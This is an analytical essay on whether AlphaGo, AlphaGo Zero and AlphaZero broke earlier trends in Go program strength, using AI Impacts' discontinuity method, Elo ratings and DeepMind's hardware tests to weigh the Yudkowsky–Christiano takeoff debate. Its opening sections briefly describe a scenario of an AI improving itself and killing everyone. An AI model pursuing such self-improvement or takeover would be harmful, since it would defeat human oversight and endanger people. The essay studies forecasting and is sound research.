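# AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2: were they sudden jumps in AI progress?

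## What is being disputed, and how is a jump in progress measured?

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 are AI systems that DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, built between 2015 and 2020. Each did far better than the programs before it, and people who expect AI to progress in sudden jumps often cite them as proof. People who expect smooth progress also cite them as proof, arguing that the results are fairly close to the trend when compared with the right earlier record, or depart from it for reasons that will not apply to more important technology.

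The three cases are these:

- AlphaGo (2015–16) played the board game Go and beat first a European champion and then Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.
- AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero (2017) learned from games against themselves, with no human games to copy.
- AlphaFold 2 (2020) predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its amino acids.

### Two views of takeoff

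The dispute is mainly between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Both think AI may come to outdo people at nearly everything, and that this could end very badly. They disagree about "takeoff", the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming.

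The dispute is older than any of the three systems. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world over decades, much as steam power did. Christiano later argued for the gradual side in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and he and Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of online conversations in 2021. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a readable summary the next year in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

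Christiano predicts that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would then average roughly 19% a year for four years before it reached 100% in any one year. He reasons that if somebody can build a remarkable machine, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse one earlier, and that one would still have been worth a great deal. With enough people looking for profit, the worse version comes first and changes the world somewhat before the better one changes it entirely. Although Christiano is labeled a "gradualist", Alexander reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

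Yudkowsky expects no such intermediate stretch. In 2021 he described his main scenario as ordinary economic growth, around 5% a year, until an AI kills everyone. He thinks general intelligence has thresholds, as a nuclear pile does. If each fission sets off 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction dies away, but at 1.001 it grows, even though the two piles are almost identical in design. His favourite evidence is that a modest change to an ape's brain was enough to produce mathematics and spaceships. He adds that an AI able to improve AI would feed its gains back into its own development.

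Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting apes for science or technology, so easy gains could go untouched for millions of years, but that companies selling AI will take such gains. He also expects systems that are mediocre at self-improvement to arrive well before excellent ones.

Much practical planning depends on who is right. In a slow takeoff, researchers can study weaker systems and learn from their failures, and governments have time to react. In a fast one, the method for keeping a powerful AI safe must be ready before anyone can test it on such an AI. In *continuity assumptions*, alignment researcher Jan Kulveit counts intuitions about whether the world is continuous among the few main sources of disagreement about AI safety.

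### Why argue about Go?

Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so both sides argue from past events. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky's favourite examples are nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin, human evolution, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, while Christiano's are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, ships, computers, chess programs and world output. With so many comparisons available, anyone can find one that supports their view, which Alexander describes with an old joke, "reference class tennis".

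The DeepMind systems have two advantages over most of that list. They are AI, built by a modern laboratory with neural networks, and their performance can be compared with what came before and after, using ratings for Go programs and test results for protein prediction. The size of the advance is therefore at least partly a matter of record, whereas the size of Bitcoin's jump is much harder to establish.

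These cases are evidence about how much forecasters should trust smooth trends in AI by default, but they can't settle how fast takeoff will be. A Go program doesn't run a business or write its own successor, so a jump in Go would not establish that takeoff will be fast. Smooth progress in Go would not establish that it will be slow either, because steady technical progress can still carry a system across a threshold at which its effects change abruptly.

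### The gradualist claim has a condition

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, explained the gradualist view in a comment under the second of the 2021 conversations. He wrote that when people put a lot of effort into improving some measure, it will grow relatively continuously, and that the more effort goes in, the more one can rely on the trend. He added that the trend in effort must itself be holding steady. This is a weaker claim than saying that every straight line on a graph stays straight, which a single broken trend would refute.

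Progress in a neglected field can jump because easy improvements remain, and one capable team can make several at once. In a crowded field, where many well-funded groups compete to improve the same measure, somebody has already made the easy improvements. Progress then comes from many small gains found by many people, and their sum tends to grow smoothly even if each gain arrives at random.

To conclude that takeoff will be slow, a gradualist also needs a second premise, that people will put a lot of effort into the relevant AI abilities before any system is powerful enough to be decisive. Shah treated this as a separate claim and gave separate reasons for it, mainly what AI researchers were already trying to do. The second premise could fail even if the first holds. If the decisive advance came from an area of AI in which hardly anyone had invested, a gradualist could be right about crowded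 fields and still be surprised.

Shah also made an exception for known thresholds, such as the speed needed to reach orbit or the critical mass of a bomb, where he thinks people can and should predict a jump. He thinks such thresholds are rare and sees none in AI. Yudkowsky clearly disagrees with him about AI.

In its conditional form, the claim offers a small-investment explanation of the DeepMind results, which is that they jumped because little money and few people had gone into the problem before. This is reasonable, but no observation could count against gradualism if every smooth trend counts as a success for it and every jump is taken afterwards to show that the field was neglected. Testing the view therefore requires an independent measure of effort, based on the staff, money and computing hardware that went into a problem before the jump. A large jump in a demonstrably crowded field,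 with no sudden rise in spending, would be real evidence against Christiano, whereas both men would expect a jump in a field of hobbyists.

### Counting a jump in years

"Sudden" needs a unit. The one most often used in this debate comes from AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, the group converts an advance into the number of years it would have taken at the earlier pace, and then takes off the years that really went by:

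> jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the old record

Suppose the top rating among programs for some board game rose by 50 points a year for a decade, reaching 2,000 in 2010, and a new program then reached 2,700 in 2012. At the earlier rate, that 700-point gain would have taken 14 years. It took two, so the new program is 12 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts classifies a jump of at least ten years as a substantial discontinuity and one of at least a hundred years as a large one.

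The final subtraction matters because a large gain after a long pause may only return the field to its earlier trend. If the record had stayed at 2,000 for 14 years and then risen to 2,700 at once, the gain would have looked dramatic, but it would have equaled 14 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the 14 years that had passed would leave a jump of zero.

The same idea applies to ratios when a quantity grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 10% a year, doubling takes about 7.3 years, so a doubling one year after the last record puts the field about 6.3 years ahead of the trend.

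The hard part of this calculation is choosing the "earlier yearly rate". If the invented program's rivals had recently been gaining 100 points a year instead of 50, the same newcomer would be only five years ahead and would drop off the list. The assumed shape of the curve can matter even more. In work on warships summarised in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts found eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships from 1637 to 1876, and six in their displacement, using its usual assumption of linear or exponential growth. A steeper, hyperbolic curve through the same data leaves no jump above ten years in either measure. AI Impacts therefore reserves "robust" for cases in which a researcher judged that there had been a clear trend and that the new result clearly broke it. That is sensible, but people who disagree about AI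 can also disagree about whether a jump meets this standard. The three cases repeatedly raise the question of which earlier record is the fairest baseline.

The method doesn't work for the first instance of something. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in the world goes from zero to one, and because the earlier rate was zero, the jump is infinitely many years. AI Impacts leaves such cases out, and finds that jumps of more than ten years are rare on measures that people naturally care about. "First program to beat a champion" is a poor measure of progress in Go for the same reason. It stays at "no" for decades and then changes to "yes", whether the winning program is slightly or much better than the last one, while a rating shows how much better it is.

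The formula also has no term for money. It measures results only against time, so a ten-year jump may reflect a new idea, ten times as many computers, or both. In its list of promising research projects, which Nuño Sempere quotes in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts singles out recent Go programs as a particularly important case and asks for their rating "adjusted for hardware".

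### Elo, dan and stones

The rating in question is Elo, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. It turns a difference in points into a prediction. If one player stands *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

> expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win worth 1 and a draw worth half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, a lead of 230 about 0.79, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. Put as odds, every 400 points multiply the stronger side's chances by ten.

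Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so "doubling" a program's Elo makes no sense, and steady progress is naturally expressed as a fixed number of points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* therefore assumes a straight-line trend. Ratings also depend on who played whom, so when a laboratory rates a new program mostly by games against its own earlier versions, the gaps at the top may be too wide. This weakness is particularly relevant to DeepMind's programs. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that Elo is a shaky measure far above the human level.

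Go players have an older ranking system. Amateurs rise through the kyu grades, which count down to 1, and then the amateur dan grades, which count up. One grade corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places on the board before the game, so a 2-dan amateur who takes three stones against a 5-dan amateur has a roughly even game. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9, on which each step is worth only a fraction of a stone. Readers who confuse the two scales will greatly overestimate the gap between a strong amateur and a top professional, and this mistake may have contributed to some of the amazement at AlphaGo's rise.

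Christiano uses "stone" in yet another way, to mean a fixed amount of Elo. He sets one stone at about 230 points, following a conversion in DeepMind's AlphaGo paper that he has some doubts about. A program one stone stronger than another should then score 79% against it, and a program five stones stronger, or 1,150 points, should lose about one game in 750. Stones in this sense measure winning chances, and their number may not match the number of real stones that would make a game even, because a strong player gets more out of an extra stone than a weak one does.

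### Jump, surprise, impact

People on both sides mix up three claims about a system such as AlphaGo, each of which can be true without the others: that it broke the trend on some measure of progress, that it surprised people, and that it changed the world suddenly.

A sudden jump in a measure can have little practical effect. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 40 kilometres into the air, far higher than anything people had managed before, but it had almost no effect on the war. Steady growth can also have abrupt effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper; in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed, though the growth rate is the same. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he says that progress can look smooth in retrospect, on a well-chosen graph, and still affect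 people abruptly.

Surprise is the loosest of the three, because it depends as much on the observers as on the machine. They may not have looked at the trend, or may have looked at the wrong one. They may also have had no way of knowing about the progress, as when a laboratory works in private for two years before announcing a result, and the public sees one large improvement where the staff saw a series of small ones. A failed forecast is therefore weak evidence of a jump unless the forecasters knew the earlier record and had a fair idea of who was working on the problem.

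The distinction also shows why Yudkowsky and Christiano often argue about different things. Christiano claims that progress is gradual on measures that many people are paid to improve, and he infers that the effects on the world will be gradual too. Yudkowsky cares mostly about the effects, which he thinks can be abrupt even when the measures improve gradually. But when he says that AlphaGo caught gradualists flat-footed, he is appealing to surprise, and Christiano's natural reply is to ask how Go programs' ratings had changed over time.

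## How far above the earlier trend was AlphaGo, and how much did hardware and staff explain?

### A stone a year

Records of Go programs' progress before AlphaGo are patchy but fairly consistent about the pace. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), published two years before AlphaGo's first match, Katja Grace estimated from the ratings she could find that programs had gained about one stone (one amateur grade) a year for three decades.

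Some of her evidence comes from the Ing Cup, a contest for Go programs that ran until 2000. The winner then played young human players of about 6 dan, who gave it a handicap, with larger prizes for wins at smaller handicaps. Programs gained a little under a stone a year in these games, but unevenly. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over another three years. The best later evidence comes from KGS, an online Go server that rates programs and people together. Zen, one of the strongest programs, gained close to one dan a year there from 2009. Estimates for the years before such servers are much weaker because, as the Go programmer David Fotland warned, programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

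Nick Wedd listed public games between people and leading programs, and plotted them in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. To put every game on one scale, he assumed that an amateur grade equals one handicap stone, a professional grade equals a third of a stone, and a 9-dan professional is as strong as an amateur 9-dan would be. For example, at the end of 1997, three young Taiwanese players, whom he treated as 6-dan amateurs, each gave the leading program, Handtalk, 11 stones. Two lost and one won, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu.

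Wedd acknowledges that his data mix ratings from national associations and servers that differ considerably, and that the program in a given match may have been a grade or so weaker than the best of its day. The worst problem for judging AlphaGo is hardware. At an event in November 2014, the programs ran on laptops with two processor cores. Eleven months later, AlphaGo played on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Wedd's graph plots both results simply as the strength of leading programs at the time.

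Extra processing power did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. A chess program uses more power to read further ahead, then applies a formula to judge who is winning, and nobody had a good formula of that kind for Go. In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search gave Go programs a way to use the extra power. The program judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting how many each side wins. It spends more of these trial games, or rollouts, on the moves that have done well so far. Extra processors allow more rollouts, which give better estimates.

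Grace found that each doubling of computing power then added something like 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns, so a program would win roughly 65% of games against a copy of itself running on half the hardware. She judged this consistent with hardware accounting for around half of all progress in Go. The trend of a stone a year therefore included gains from hardware, with perhaps half a stone a year coming from better methods. A comparison that deducts hardware's contribution from AlphaGo's gain should deduct it from the earlier gains too.

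### Neural networks before AlphaGo

Late in 2014, Go programmers began training deep neural networks on records of human games to predict the next move from the board position. A network by Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey predicted the human move about 44% of the time. Another, by a team that included AlphaGo's two lead developers, David Silver and Aja Huang, reached 55%. Neither played especially well, partly because a network can predict most ordinary moves and still miss the one or two that decide a game.

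Facebook built a much stronger program. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained a 12-layer network to predict the next three moves instead of one. Training took around two weeks on four graphics chips in a single computer. The network was only about two percentage points more accurate than Silver and Huang's earlier one, but it won 72.6% of games against Pachi, an open-source Monte Carlo program running 100,000 rollouts a move, while the earlier network had won 11%. Without any search, the Facebook network held a rank of 3 dan on KGS, whereas Clark and Storkey's network had played at an estimated 4–5 kyu. With tree search added, the program held 5 dan, which Tian and Zhu considered level with every leading program except AlphaGo.

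Facebook's first version went onto KGS in August 2015 and its 3-dan version followed in November, both before DeepMind had published anything about AlphaGo's matches. Two researchers had therefore combined neural networks and tree search independently. Progress in computer Go would have sped up in 2016 even without DeepMind, though probably by less.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo uses two neural networks to reduce the search. A policy network narrows it to a few likely moves at each turn. A value network estimates who is winning, so the search need not follow every line to the end.

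DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games by strong amateurs on KGS, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, DeepMind adjusted the copy to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After a day of training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

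The value network was harder to train. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, which it largely memorised because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result. DeepMind then had the self-trained policy network play itself 30 million times and took one position from each game. Trained on those positions, the value network did nearly as well on new games as on its training games. This gave Go programs a good way to evaluate positions, which they had lacked.

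A third, much cruder policy plays out the rollouts. It predicts the human move only 24% of the time, but it picks a move in two microseconds, while the full policy network takes three milliseconds.

During a game AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps, many times for each move:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the branch with the highest value of Q + u at each turn. Q is the average result of earlier tries with that move, and u is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few tries.
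2. When it reaches a position at the edge of the tree, it may extend the tree there. The policy network then gives each legal move a starting probability, P.
3. It scores the position twice, once with the value network and once by playing a single rollout to the end of the game.
4. It adds the combined score to the record of every move on the path that led there.

The two quantities that guide the search are, in simplified form:

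> bonus u is proportional to P ÷ (1 + number of tries so far)
>
> score of a position = ½ × value network's estimate + ½ × rollout result

A move with a starting probability of 40% begins with eight times the bonus of a move at 5%. After nine tries, a move's bonus has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, and the search turns to other moves unless the results have been good. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. This is safer than choosing the move with the highest average result, which a few outliers can distort.

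AlphaGo played better when the human-trained network proposed the moves, even though the self-trained copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on one.

### The matches and the ratings

DeepMind ran a tournament between AlphaGo and five other programs, including the two strongest commercial ones, Crazy Stone and Zen. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of its 495 games. Such a lopsided record shows that AlphaGo was far stronger, but it is a poor measure of how much stronger. If all 495 games had been against one opponent, a single loss would suggest a lead of about 1,080 Elo points, and a second loss would cut that to about 960. DeepMind therefore also had AlphaGo give its opponents four handicap stones. It still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against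 Zen and 99% against Pachi.

In October 2015, a version of AlphaGo running on a large cluster of computers beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2-dan, 5–0 in formal games. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which allowed less thinking time. DeepMind used all ten games in its ratings, which put AlphaGo at 3,140 and Fan Hui at 2,908. That lead corresponds to winning about 79% of games, close to the eight out of ten that AlphaGo won. The comparison with people therefore rests on very few games, but the gap between AlphaGo and other programs does not depend on them.

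A later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Lee won the fourth game, and every game ended in a resignation (Wikipedia, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*). Five games are also too few to establish a rating, since a program exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four of them about 19% of the time. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates play at the top human level to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. She estimates that programs took at least 30 years to go from human beginner level to beyond the best professionals.

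Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. CPUs are ordinary processors, and GPUs are graphics chips, which run neural networks much faster. The last column converts AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, which DeepMind rated at 1,929, into stones at 230 points per stone.

| Version of AlphaGo | CPUs | GPUs | Elo | Stones above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 1.1 |
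| Single machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 3.5 |
| Single machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 4.0 |
| Single machine, used in the tournament | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| Cluster | 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 4.4 |
| Cluster | 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 5.0 |
| Cluster that beat Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 5.3 |
| Largest cluster tested | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 5.4 |

Some accounts of AlphaGo list 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, while others list 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The version that played Fan Hui used the smaller configuration. DeepMind tried the larger one only in this hardware test, where it rated 28 points higher.

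### On trend, or a decade early?

DeepMind said that people had thought a win like the one over Fan Hui was at least a decade away. After the Lee match, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, again described the milestone as a decade early (*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016). Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* described AlphaGo as "coming out of nowhere", in contrast to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which a dedicated team had worked on for ten years before it beat the world champion.

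These accounts compare AlphaGo with what people had expected. In ratings, a program ten years ahead of a trend of one stone a year should be about ten stones above that trend. But in DeepMind's own tournament, even AlphaGo running on the largest cluster was only 5.4 stones above the best rival.

Christiano went further and at first denied that there had been much of a jump. In September 2021 he discussed the numbers online with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Christiano reasoned that Go programs had reached about 4–5 amateur dan in 2012, and that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four years later was 4–5 stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from more hardware. That is roughly a stone a year, the same rate as before. He thought the best human players were only one or two stones stronger than that version and that DeepMind could close that gap with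 more computing power, so he concluded that beating them was "really just not a big discontinuity".

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought going from a 5-dan amateur to a 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap, and he doubted that the earlier programs had been 5 dan under normal playing conditions. He also distrusted the unit, because someone looking back could have tried several measures until one made AlphaGo look predictable.

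Christiano has the stronger argument about which unit to use. Grace published the trend of one stone a year in 2013, so nobody could have chosen it to fit AlphaGo. DeepMind's handicap games provide another check because they measure the gap in actual stones. The four-stone handicap in those games was worth about half a stone less than the usual kind, but AlphaGo's 77% score against Crazy Stone adds roughly another stone. The single-machine version was therefore about four and a half handicap stones stronger than Crazy Stone. The Elo figures give a similar gap of 4.2 stones. Christiano did concede, in the same conversation, that he had understated how much AlphaGo still had to improve to reach Lee Sedol's level.

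Christiano's estimate wrongly spreads AlphaGo's lead of 4–5 stones over four years. DeepMind measured that lead against the latest versions of Crazy Stone and Zen, both of which had reached 6 dan on KGS. The Crazy Stone version dates from 2015, so AlphaGo gained those stones on programs from the same year.

Corrected for this, AlphaGo was clearly ahead of trend, by two to five years depending on the baseline. The version that beat Fan Hui gained 5.3 stones on the programs of 2015 in a year at most, which puts it four or five years ahead. Compared with the 4–5 dan programs of 2012, it gained between six and seven and a half stones in about four years, which puts it two or three years ahead. The results differ because ordinary programs gained only a stone or two between 2012 and 2015, so part of AlphaGo's gain only brought Go programs back up to the earlier trend. Both results are well short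 of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. They apply only to the AlphaGo of October 2015, and AlphaGo Zero was much stronger in 2017.

Slow progress in 2012–15 also helps explain why people talked of needing another decade. On Wedd's scale, a 6-dan program needed three more stones to match a 9-dan professional. Gaining them would have taken three years at the long-run pace, but between four and a half and nine years at the 2012–15 pace.

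### Two states of the art

A trend over time doesn't account for the resources used to build and run each program. In January 2017, Sarah Constantin compared rates of progress across AI and doubted that AlphaGo had beaten the trend after adjusting for its hardware. She noted that multiplying the hardware many times over had added Elo points only at a roughly steady or falling rate. Her comparison has the same problem with dates as Christiano's, because she mistook the Crazy Stone in DeepMind's tournament for a 2008 program. But she also cited Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had made a more careful version of the argument in late February 2016, shortly before the Lee match.

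Brundage argued that a field has several states of the art at once, including the best that a small team can do with a few computers and the best that a large, expert team can do with a great many. Crazy Stone belongs to the first kind and the AlphaGo cluster to the second, so the difference between their ratings does not measure progress in either. One or two people typically worked on a leading Go program, as at Facebook, while DeepMind had between 15 and 20, including computer Go specialists such as Silver and Huang. Brundage did not find it surprising that such a team made progress with so much hardware, and he wanted to adjust AlphaGo's result for hardware, data and effort before calling it a breakthrough.

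He gave particular weight to DeepMind's hardware test. With no change in method, AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2,200 on the weakest configuration to well over 3,000 on the strongest, roughly the gap between a good amateur and a professional. He also pointed out that DeepMind's tournament did not include AlphaGo's newest rivals. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly using neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, and Facebook's program had gained two or three dan in a few months. AlphaGo's lead over those programs would be somewhat smaller.

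Brundage concluded that AlphaGo's gain over earlier programs on equal hardware was probably real, but much smaller than the gap between the cluster version and those programs. He thought people should be at least slightly less impressed by AlphaGo.

### What the single machine shows

DeepMind's tests allow a partial check of this argument. Human data is the easiest factor to rule out, since access to human games cannot explain why AlphaGo was better than Facebook's program. DeepMind trained its policy network on about 160,000 games from the KGS server, and Tian and Zhu, who built Facebook's program, had about 170,000 from the same server. Tian and Zhu also trained on a smaller set of professional games, which produced a stronger player more quickly.

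The large cluster explains only a little of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. The version that beat Fan Hui used 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs as the single-machine version, and was rated 250 points higher, or about one stone. Christiano deducted this stone for hardware. The single-machine version already led Crazy Stone by the other 4.2 stones. DeepMind ran the other programs on machines of the same specification, using the best configuration each could support.

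They could not use all of it, however. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and Zen on 8, both without GPUs, while AlphaGo had 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. With just one GPU, AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone falls to 1.1 stones. A second GPU adds 557 points, and the next six together add only 152. So although the one-GPU result looks like strong support for Brundage, most of the improvement from amateur to professional level that impressed him came from adding a second GPU, which almost any laboratory could afford.

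Brundage thought the best comparison would be between AlphaGo and Facebook's program on the same hardware. Nobody ran that match, but both programs can be compared with Crazy Stone. Facebook's program, using four GPUs, held 5 dan on KGS, one rank below Crazy Stone's best. AlphaGo with four GPUs was four stones above Crazy Stone. Differences in processors, thinking time and rating conditions could change the gap by a stone or so, but they are unlikely to remove it.

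What separated the two programs? Probably not mainly the networks that proposed moves. DeepMind's self-trained policy network, playing without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts a move, and Facebook's won 72.6% at the same setting. That difference is worth only about 130 Elo points, though the two groups used different versions of Pachi. The value network mattered more. Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo one at a time, with the machine unchanged:

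| Parts in use, on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Rollouts alone | 1,457 |

Without its value network, AlphaGo loses 474 rating points, or about two stones, and becomes the kind of program Facebook was also building. It is still about two stones stronger than Crazy Stone. Without either network, it falls roughly 470 points below Crazy Stone, even though it runs on more processors. Hardware alone did not make AlphaGo strong, although the networks would have been too slow to use without GPUs.

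Running Crazy Stone on DeepMind's cluster would have increased its CPUs from 32 to 1,202, a little over five doublings. At Grace's figure of about 100 points per doubling, with no diminishing returns, it would have gained about 520 points and reached about 2,450, still about 440 points below AlphaGo on a single machine. That estimate is generous, because Monte Carlo programs gained less from computers linked together than from one large machine.

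If hardware accounted for half of the earlier trend, better methods had been adding only about half a stone a year. AlphaGo's lead on a single machine, after a small deduction for its extra CPUs, is about four stones. By this measure, its improvement in method equals seven or eight years of earlier progress. The estimate is rough, because Grace's figure of half is approximate and because the calculation makes no deduction for AlphaGo's eight GPUs. With one GPU, the estimate drops to about two years. Still, adjusting for hardware does not reliably shrink the jump, although Brundage and Constantin expected it to. The adjustment removes a stone from AlphaGo's lead, but it also removes about half of the trend with which they compare it.

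However, these tests used the machine AlphaGo played on, and DeepMind needed far more hardware to train it. It used 50 GPUs for about three weeks to train the policy network on human games, another day to improve it through self-play, and a week to train the value network. That is about 1,450 GPU-days, not counting failed experiments or the 30 million games that supplied the value network's training positions. Tian and Zhu used four GPUs for two weeks, or 56 GPU-days. No hobbyist could have produced even the single-machine AlphaGo in 2015, so it does not show what a small budget could have achieved.

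### What the staff explains

DeepMind's data don't allow a similar test for staff, because they can't show how strong AlphaGo would have been with fifteen fewer researchers. The researchers produced the value network, the self-play training and the software that kept hundreds of processors busy. Counting these as improvements in method and then deducting staff as a separate factor would count the same work twice. More staff explains why the improvements came together so quickly in one program, but they were still real improvements.

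The evidence on staffing supports the small-investment explanation. Grace recorded who was working on Go in 2013, before the jump, and listed Zen, Crazy Stone, Pachi and six other programs as the work of individuals or pairs, and five more as the work of university groups. According to computer-go.info, growing numbers of programmers had worked on Go full time since about 1990, but large companies began to put significant resources into it only around the time of AlphaGo. The AlphaGo paper has twenty authors. The jump therefore came with a sudden rise in effort, as Christiano's view requires.

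Brundage's distinction between two states of the art helps the gradualist side less than it first appears to. If AlphaGo belongs with programs that large teams build on large clusters, it has no predecessors in Go. Without an earlier trend for such programs, one can't calculate the size of a jump or conclude that AlphaGo was on trend. AI Impacts had the same difficulty with the first scooter of a new brand.

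Brundage also noted that the same methods would probably have failed twenty years earlier for lack of computing power. If DeepMind had instead begun ten or twenty years later than it did, with much faster chips, its first serious attempt might have gone from amateur strength to far beyond any human player in a single step. Low investment before 2015 left room for AlphaGo's jump, and a longer period of neglect could have produced a larger one, which should worry people who expect AI progress to be gradual.

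## How much further did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero go in Go?

DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo after the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. A version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against professionals and then beat Ke Jie. In October 2017 DeepMind described a stronger program, AlphaGo Zero, in *Nature*. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was two to five years ahead of trend, but the program was still improving fast, so a fair measure of the jump in Go has to include its successors.

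### Learning from its own search

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a program that, unlike earlier versions, starts from random moves and learns only from games against itself. One neural network replaces the old policy and value networks. Its input is only the black and white stones, without the features that DeepMind's engineers had designed for earlier versions. The program no longer plays rollouts and relies on the network alone to judge a position.

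The network takes a board position and produces p, a probability for each legal move, and v, an estimate of the result. At first both are worthless. But a tree search guided by the network plays better than the network by itself, because it looks ahead, and late in the game it reaches finished positions that the rules can score. AlphaGo Zero improves by training the network to imitate the search:

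1. The program plays a game against itself and runs a tree search before each move.
2. It records how the search divided its tries among the possible moves. These shares are called π.
3. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π, and v closer to z.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games, which produces better values of π to learn from.

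Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

> error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c × (size of the network's weights)²

The first term is large when the network predicts the winner badly. The second is smallest when p matches π, and the last discourages extreme weights. If the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search uses 400 of its 800 tries on it, training pushes that probability towards 50%. The next search can then look further down that line.

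The first AlphaGo's self-play training gave credit to every move in a won game, including the bad ones. In AlphaGo Zero, the search provides a separate training target for each move. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky compared this to Christiano's idea of "capability amplification", in which a system first gets extra help to reach a better answer and then learns to give that answer directly.

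The network was also much deeper. Facebook's 2015 network had 12 layers, while the larger of AlphaGo Zero's two networks had 79, by the count in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Connections that skip over layers, a technique from image recognition, made it possible to train a network that deep.

In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected the Go board to get eight training positions out of each one, but AlphaZero dropped this step because it doesn't work in the other two games. AlphaGo Zero had also replaced its best network only when a new one won 55% of games against it, while AlphaZero updated a single network continuously.

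### From 3,144 to 5,185

AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, which reached Master's level after 21 days and eventually beat Master 89–11.

The table gives DeepMind's ratings. TPUs are Google's own chips for running neural networks. The last column again uses 230 points per stone and a rating of 1,929 for Crazy Stone.

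| Version | Hardware during games | Elo | Stones above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 7.9 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4 TPUs | about 4,350 | 10.5 |
| AlphaZero, 34 hours | 4 TPUs | about 4,430 | 10.9 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 12.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 14.2 |

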